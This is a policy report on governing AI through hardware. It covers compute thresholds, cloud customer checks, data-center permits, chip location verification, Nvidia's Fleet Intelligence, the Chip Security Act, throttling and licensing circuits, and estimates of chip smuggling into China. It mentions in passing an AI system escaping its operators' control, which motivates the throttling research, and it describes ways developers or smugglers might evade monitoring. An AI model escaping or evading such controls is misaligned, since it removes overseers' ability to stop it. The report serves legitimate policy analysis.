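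The revoked federal order came closer to regulating hardware directly. It required companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit. An inspector can count chips in a building more easily than reconstruct a training run. The Commerce Department proposed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order before the department finalized them.

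### Who is renting the chips?

The United States has considered requiring cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identification rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. Under Biden's 2023 order, cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

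The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but appears never to have finalized it. California's legislature passed its own version in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill defined such a cluster by the same limit of 10²⁰ operations a second. SB 53 left these provisions out.

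The export rule of November 2026 requires chip sellers to ask who will rent the chips in foreign data centers, but apparently not in American ones. A Chinese developer that rents American chips may therefore face more scrutiny in Malaysia than in the United States, unless the American cloud company chooses to ask.

Identification rules would help with AI oversight mainly when a developer rents its computing, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. Even then, the cloud company usually can't see whether a customer is training a model or running one, and a customer could hide the size of a project by spreading it across several accounts or companies. This would be easier to do with inference than with a single large training run.

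### Permits and power connections

Local governments have more immediate power over data centers than most national AI regulators do. A data center needs planning permission, usually an environmental permit for its backup generators, and a connection to the grid. Refusing any of these can stop a project.

Governments have mostly used their power over domestic data centers for reasons unrelated to AI. In Ireland, data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The grid operator had already said it would accept no new data centers around Dublin until 2028 because it feared shortages. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections if the data center's operator provides enough generation or storage to match its demand.

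Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 to save land and electricity. Many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which grew into one of the region's largest data-center markets. The pause eased the strain on Singapore's grid but did little to reduce computing overall.

In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking-water wells. The developer had kept the intended user secret. Such secrecy is common in the industry, and it limits what an AI regulator can learn from a permit application. The city could learn how much water and power the building would use without learning whose models would run there.

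Texas has gone further than most states in letting officials cut off a data center's electricity. A 2025 law lets the grid operator have power cut to new users of 75 megawatts or more during an emergency. That is enough power to run roughly 60,000 H100s, not counting cooling. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and it gives no one authority to disconnect a data center because of the model it is training.

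The EU also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use. The reports serve another purpose but could help with AI oversight. They cover sites with as few as about 400 H100s, far below any AI threshold, but they are annual and do not show what the machines were doing.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to link local opposition to the risks of AI itself. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. A building ban would be a blunt way to do that, because it would leave existing data centers running, including those that could already train a model past the 10²⁶-operation threshold in weeks, and would favor the companies that own them.

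### Are rules on equipment safer in court?

American law gives governments more freedom to regulate machines than speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts, so a law that dictates those choices can violate the First Amendment. MPR News' *Why it's hard for states to regulate social media, AI* describes how Minnesota has faced this problem in enforcing its new laws on social media warning labels and AI-generated nude images.

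A limit on electricity or chips looks more like a factory regulation. If it affects speech only incidentally, courts apply the more lenient test of *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. That test requires the government to have an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict no more speech than that purpose requires. The TikTok law survived a similar level of review.

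A rule on equipment can still violate the First Amendment. In 1971 Minnesota put a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. It exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because the state had singled out the press, and then a handful of publishers within it. An AI developer could argue that chips are like paper and ink, and that a high compute threshold also burdens only a few companies. The state would reply that it chose those companies because their models were dangerous, regardless of the opinions in their output. That reason is stronger than Minnesota's, but courts have not settled how far a model or its output counts as speech.

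A requirement to get permission before releasing a model would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export license. The panel treated the code as speech and the license as a prior restraint, a requirement for official approval before publication. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question remained open. Model weights are harder for a human to read than source code, which weakens the comparison.

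A law can also use hardware to determine whom it covers, but then require those companies to publish information. SB 53 covers developers based on a count of computing operations and requires them to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks. In 2024, the appeals court that had heard Bernstein's case blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Developers could argue that SB 53 similarly forces them to express an opinion about catastrophe. California could answer that SB 53 requires facts about a company's product and safety practices, which courts more readily allow a state to demand.

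Inspection raises separate problems. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* who would verify how companies use their chips, how the verifiers would protect what they learned, and whether the process would expose trade secrets. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law giving officials instant access to a cloud company's customer list could fail for the same reason, though a law that allowed such a review might not.

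A court can strike down an agency's regulation because Congress never authorized it, but a threshold written into a statute isn't open to that challenge, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, and a House draft released in June 2026 would have blocked some of them for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

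Hardware rules are therefore least likely to fail on free-speech grounds when they apply generally and have ordinary physical aims, such as preventing blackouts. A rule that targets a few developers because of what their models might write is more useful for AI oversight but easier to challenge on those grounds.

### Five harms

Hardware rules work best against the training of a dangerous new general-purpose model. A regulator that knows about the training run can demand tests or protection against theft before anyone outside the company has a copy. Smaller specialized models can escape these rules. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, because they could help someone design a pathogen. A run of that size takes about 33 H100s for 90 days, and a university department could own that many. The European and state laws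 have no special threshold for biology.

Large-scale deployment also depends on hardware. If one copy of a model needs 32 chips, a data center with 32,500 of them can run about a thousand copies at once, each serving many people. A government could limit that capacity by restricting power connections or ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer. But the thresholds in the laws above don't include compute used for inference. A cap would also slow a fraudster and a student by the same amount, so rules on what a service may do would still be necessary.

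Chatbot harm to minors depends mainly on the design of the product. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service offering artificial companions. His mother sued the company, which argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. A companion service can run on a model well below any compute threshold. Even with a larger model, a single death would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California addressed companion chatbots in a separate law, which requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors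 regularly that they are talking to a machine.

Sexual deepfakes need even less computing. Training the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, took 150,000 chip-hours on A100s, according to its developers. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Anyone could download the model and run it on a gaming PC. Large models can cause the same harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform. The Commission used the DSA for that investigation. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, whatever the size of the model.

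Cyberattacks run on downloaded models are the hardest case for hardware rules. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands for stealing files from infected computers. By the six-operations formula, the model took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the EU threshold. The software accessed the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the host could have closed the account. A month later the security firm ESET found ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model running on a computer the attacker controlled, so no host could have cut off access. The ransomware turned out to be a university experiment. A compute threshold can help only before release, by making the developer of a sufficiently large model test how well the model can hack and decide whether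 to publish the weights. After release, governments have to rely on laws against hacking and on getting software owners to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

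## Can AI chips report where they are and what they are doing?

American export officials know where a seller said it would send a chip, but often not where the chip is a year later. Smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of AI chips since 2022, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Location verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a chip is where its owner says it is. More ambitious proposals would have the chip record what it computes, or slow down or stop if its owner broke the rules.

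### Measuring distance by delay

A signal covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply one millisecond later, the signal has traveled there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A radio signal through air is about half again as fast, so a cautious inspector might use 150 instead of 100.

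Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose it is in Johor, about 30 kilometers from a trusted "landmark server" in Singapore. A reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip was within 200 kilometers of the server. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, a reply over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

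The server must also verify that the right chip replied. Recent Nvidia GPUs hold a secret cryptographic key. The server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with that key. A different computer near the server can't produce that signature without the key. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer.

Replies over networks take longer than the physical minimum because cables rarely run in straight lines, equipment along the route briefly delays each message, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the distance limit, so the test may show only that a chip close to the server is within several hundred kilometers of it. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the delay, as does placing servers nearer the data centers.

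Comparing the delays from many servers gives a more precise estimate. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes using a dozen or more servers, with a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometers). The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, gives a figure of about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. According to research described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

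The Foundation for American Innovation expects this to identify the right country almost every time. That is plausible for Malaysia, which is more than 1,000 kilometers from mainland China. It is less certain for Hanoi, which is under 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, because half the estimates are off by more than 97 kilometers.

An estimate is also easier to manipulate than an upper limit. A chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The upper limit fails only if another device can pass for the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead, and their method recognized up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests.

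A chip disconnected from the internet sends no reply. The server's operator then has a list of missing chips, and an inspector has to find out whether they are broken, in storage or in China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining delay checks with a central registry of chips, which the inspector could at least use to find out whom to ask.

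Computers sold to the same customer could also regularly check that the others were still nearby, without locating them on a map, as an engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group together.

None of these methods shows who is using a chip. A GPU in Johor would pass every test while a company in Shanghai rented it over the internet.

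### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia privately showed location software to some people for months before Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) revealed it in December 2025. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia now offers the software for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), it shows data-center operators where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' condition and checks them for tampering. It judges location from server information and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

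On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these customers prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly and called the diversion of its products "a drop in the bucket," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The November announcement came the day before House members were due to question Huang. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's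 past opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. It did not say how many it has sold, but the figures that Liang reported for July 2026 imply that all companies' chips worldwide are equivalent to about 44 million H100s. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, each equivalent to a little over two H100s, they would make up only about half a percent of that total. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because a customer planning to resell its chips in China had no reason to install optional tracking software.

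The new requirement should reach some of those customers, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. It also doesn't say whether BIS will get location data outside its audits. The announcement names only foreign neoclouds, so it seems to leave out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

Older chips are another gap. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. That leaves out the H100 and H200. Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that it was looking at options for earlier generations, TechRound reported.

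### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes the bill's central provision in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips it covers whenever a company exported, re-exported or transferred them within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible when the bill became law.

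The department could choose among chip signals, company statements and building inspections, but these differ greatly in strength. A company that has sold its chips to a smuggler can sign a false statement, and the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner could rearrange the evidence before a visit it knew about, which nuclear inspectors avoid by arriving at short notice. Inspections also require enough staff, and American officials fell far behind on their visits to China under the earlier computer controls.

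The bill has an unusual mix of supporters, including the Center for AI Safety and Dorsey (2026), who wrote the commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* for the conservative Heritage Foundation. By late November the bill had not become law, but it was one of several chip bills that Congress was considering for the annual defense bill. Negotiators expected to release the defense bill's final text in December.

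The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical measures with Nvidia representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny.

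Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence. But Nvidia has since made tracking software compulsory for a class of customers, which makes it hard to argue that checking a chip's country is infeasible. A fairer objection is that the checks are untested, because demonstrations with cooperative owners do not show how well they would work against a smuggler with time, money and possession of the chip.

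### Monitoring and limiting what a chip does

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 paper by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work and did not test the mechanisms.

This table ranks five proposals roughly from most to least ready. The last column follows Ansari's paper, except for the throttling entry, which applies the paper's definitions to a later study.

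| Proposal | Evidence so far | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing AI training from outside the program | Tests on records from a research computing center | Deployable if the data center cooperates |
| Throttling a chip | Simulation of one Nvidia GPU | Requires research and development |
| Counting a chip's operations | Circuit designs; basic counters on existing chips | Requires research and development |
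| Licenses that expire | Circuit designs | Among the least mature |
| Proof of what a training run did | Mainly theoretical proposals | Among the least mature |

Software can often recognize AI training without seeing the code or the data, by measuring how much electricity the computers use, how much data passes between them, and how busy their processors and memory are. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That error rate would still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the software misjudged 5 percent of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a developer tries to disguise the training.

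Those tests distinguished training from other computing in general, but distinguishing it from inference may be getting harder. Developers now heavily use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the approaches that worked. The attempts are inference, so a large part of such a training run can look like a chatbot answering customers.

Electricity meters give a cruder signal from outside the data center. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew a steady load of about 150 kilowatts during training. But a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often a power-based test would misclassify one as the other.

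A counter on the chip would measure compute more directly. The H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Nvidia built those counters for finding faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them. A more secure design would put a second processor, in a tamper-evident case, between the AI chip and everything else. It would monitor every instruction and piece of data, though nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had started when his paper appeared, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

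The same counters could support expiring licenses. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, has designed a small security circuit that holds a "usage allowance." The allowance falls as the chip works, and when it runs out the owner needs a new signed license. Petrie would scatter 10,000 of these circuits across a chip, so that disabling a few would achieve nothing. Each takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The design does not yet have a working prototype.

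Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Unlike with location checks, the regulator would not have to find a smuggled chip, because the chip would stop working when its license ran out. However, an honest customer's chips would also stop working if the licensing system failed.

Proof of training would let a developer show which training run its chips had carried out. The developer might save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results matched the saved copies. This would reveal a false account of a declared run, but to rule out undeclared runs on other chips, the inspector would also need a reliable count of all the developer's chips. Ansari considers such proofs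 among the mechanisms an international treaty would need most.

Throttling would slow a chip without turning it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues tested it in a simulation of Nvidia's A100. They restricted different parts of the chip's memory system while it ran calculations typical of models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. They wanted a limit that software could not remove, partly in case an AI system escaped its operators' control.

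The effect depended on what they restricted. Cutting the L2 cache, a store of frequently used data on the chip, to an eighth of its size slowed processing of the user's prompt by up to 80 percent but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of the answer. The additional circuits would be tiny, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

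The study covers inference and has not been repeated on a physical chip. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the circuits, and they leave open how anyone would detect a dangerous AI and who would have the authority to slow it down. An 80 percent cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, which could give people time to investigate. But an operator with five times as many chips could make up the difference unless the limit applied to all of them together.

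### Security, trust, cost and old chips

Nvidia has summarized its objections to such controls as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The Center for AI Safety replies that delay checks need only a software update and that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The clause would not stop a company from adding such a mechanism voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later, as Foster proposes.

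The danger from a security flaw depends on what the mechanism can do. A flaw in a location check might expose where a company keeps its chips, while a flaw in a licensing or throttling system could let an attacker disable data centers around the world. The security argument is therefore much stronger against such remote limits than against delay checks. Publishing the software helps outsiders find mistakes, and Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project.

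Foreign buyers may distrust even a harmless check. On July 31, 2025, soon after the Trump administration agreed to license H20 exports, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese officials also had another reason to discourage H20 purchases, because they wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The episode suggests that buyers may distrust a chip even if it has no tracking feature, though an official one would have given the regulator a stronger argument.

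Some buyers may accept tracking if it lets them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval.

The privacy risk also varies by method. A delay check reveals a chip's identity and rough location, which a cloud company's suppliers usually know already. Workload monitoring could reveal when a developer was training a new model and how large the model was, information that competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would value. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the records themselves until an auditor asks for them.

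The software would be cheap. IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 per chip, or under two hours' rent for an H100 at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed. According to Bot Mutiny, CSET also found that signals from the chip were the most cost-effective of the bill's options. Following up on missing chips would probably cost more than the software, as would the paperwork that resellers such as Rudometkin face.

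Chips already sold are harder to deal with. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could, with little work, add delay checks to existing chips through a firmware update. But a smuggler would not install the update, and the Chip Security Act would apply only when a company exported or transferred a chip, so it would not cover one that stayed where it was.

If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold before a rule takes effect will become less of a problem over time, falling to about half of the world's total computing power after nine months and an eighth after 27 months. But a rule that applied only to new chips would not cover those already in China, which could remain useful for years.

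## How much computing gets past the controls, and what have they achieved?

Chinese companies have three main ways of using restricted American chips. They can buy chips smuggled into China without a license, buy chips through foreign subsidiaries and keep them in another country, or rent remote access to chips that someone else owns.

Smuggling chips into China breaks American export law, although reselling them there is legal. Purchases by subsidiaries need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while renting was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. The US government can do little about a chip in Shanghai, but it can press the owner of a data center in Malaysia to cut off a customer.

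Nobody publishes reliable totals for any of these, so estimates rest on court cases, news reports and trade statistics.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

An influential early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated from reported cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a plausible value for each unknown and records the range of totals. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

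Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. It first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many sellers of restricted chips were active in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

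The two results are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both have very wide ranges and rely partly on the same news reports. The first also depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, a 25 percent detection rate would imply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, and an 80 percent rate would imply 350,000.

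A single case can also change the estimates a lot. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The same model had given 240,000 before one large American prosecution became public.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Similar gaps seem to have grown since. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone in *No Red Flags*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry.

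Such gaps don't prove smuggling. China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them, so a server that legally passes through a third country can produce a mismatch. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license. Nanos and colleagues reply that the machines from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

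They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply roughly 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate. However, the 1.5-gigawatt figure extends to a date almost a year later than Epoch AI's, and much of the data behind it is private.

Public documents show only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS thinks its totals are almost certainly too low because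 it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has ruled on the main allegation in either.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and other employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went on to China, but the only amount it specifies is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China.

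Some circumstantial evidence supports the larger figure. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the servers went to a firm in Bangkok. Running them all would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total. By comparison, one case on Epoch AI's list, which involved a company called Hao Global and ended in a plea deal, concerned only 1,776 chips.

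Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited have denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

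The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected a site in Singapore that June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In its public statement, the department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, but House Democrats are asking whether Nvidia's contacts with officials affected the case.

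BIS added Megaspeed and six other organizations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, which restricts what they can buy. A listing is an administrative decision that requires much less proof than a conviction. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the listing had stalled for months. It went ahead after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive. The scandal also revived efforts in Congress to restrict chip sales, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

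If Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the total on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The overall estimate would fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

No one disputes that Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If a Chinese company in effect owned the chips, the purchases would have needed a license.

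Because ownership can be this unclear, researchers tend to count chips in Chinese companies' overseas projects together with rented ones. Projects inside the United States are even harder to count. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center there and use it from abroad. In November 2026, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

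King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound the amount of compute that Chinese customers rent. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted those sold to China, those sold to companies that don't rent out chips, and those used by leading American developers. That left about 9 million that Chinese customers could in theory rent. Deals reported in the press add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million.

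ChinaTalk combined its estimates for rented and smuggled chips with those for legal imports and Chinese-made chips. The shares in this table are calculated from its median estimates.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36 percent |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32 percent |
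| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16 percent |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

By this count, smuggled and rented chips provide about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Grunewald reached a similar conclusion in November. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise the smuggled share from 16 to 22 percent. The 22 percent is lower than Epoch AI's own figure of one-third because the total here includes chips rented abroad.

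A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

The table also treats all computing power as equally useful, so it undervalues the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally and can use for inference. Smuggled chips may be worth less than the table implies, because Nvidia won't service them.

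The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the developer's staff can be thousands of kilometers away. The delay in communicating with distant data centers is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

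The remote-access rule of November 2026 therefore targets what may be China's largest source of compute. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. The House has passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would go further by giving the government explicit authority over cloud services. The Carnegie Endowment notes opposition from industry groups and foreign governments, and says it is difficult to decide when a service counts as an export.

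### A small agency and a bill for whistleblowers

BIS has few resources for policing this trade. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement, according to CNAS. It had fewer than 600 employees, and one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about 45 times the annual enforcement budget. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget to $313 million for 2026. CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself, since several cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

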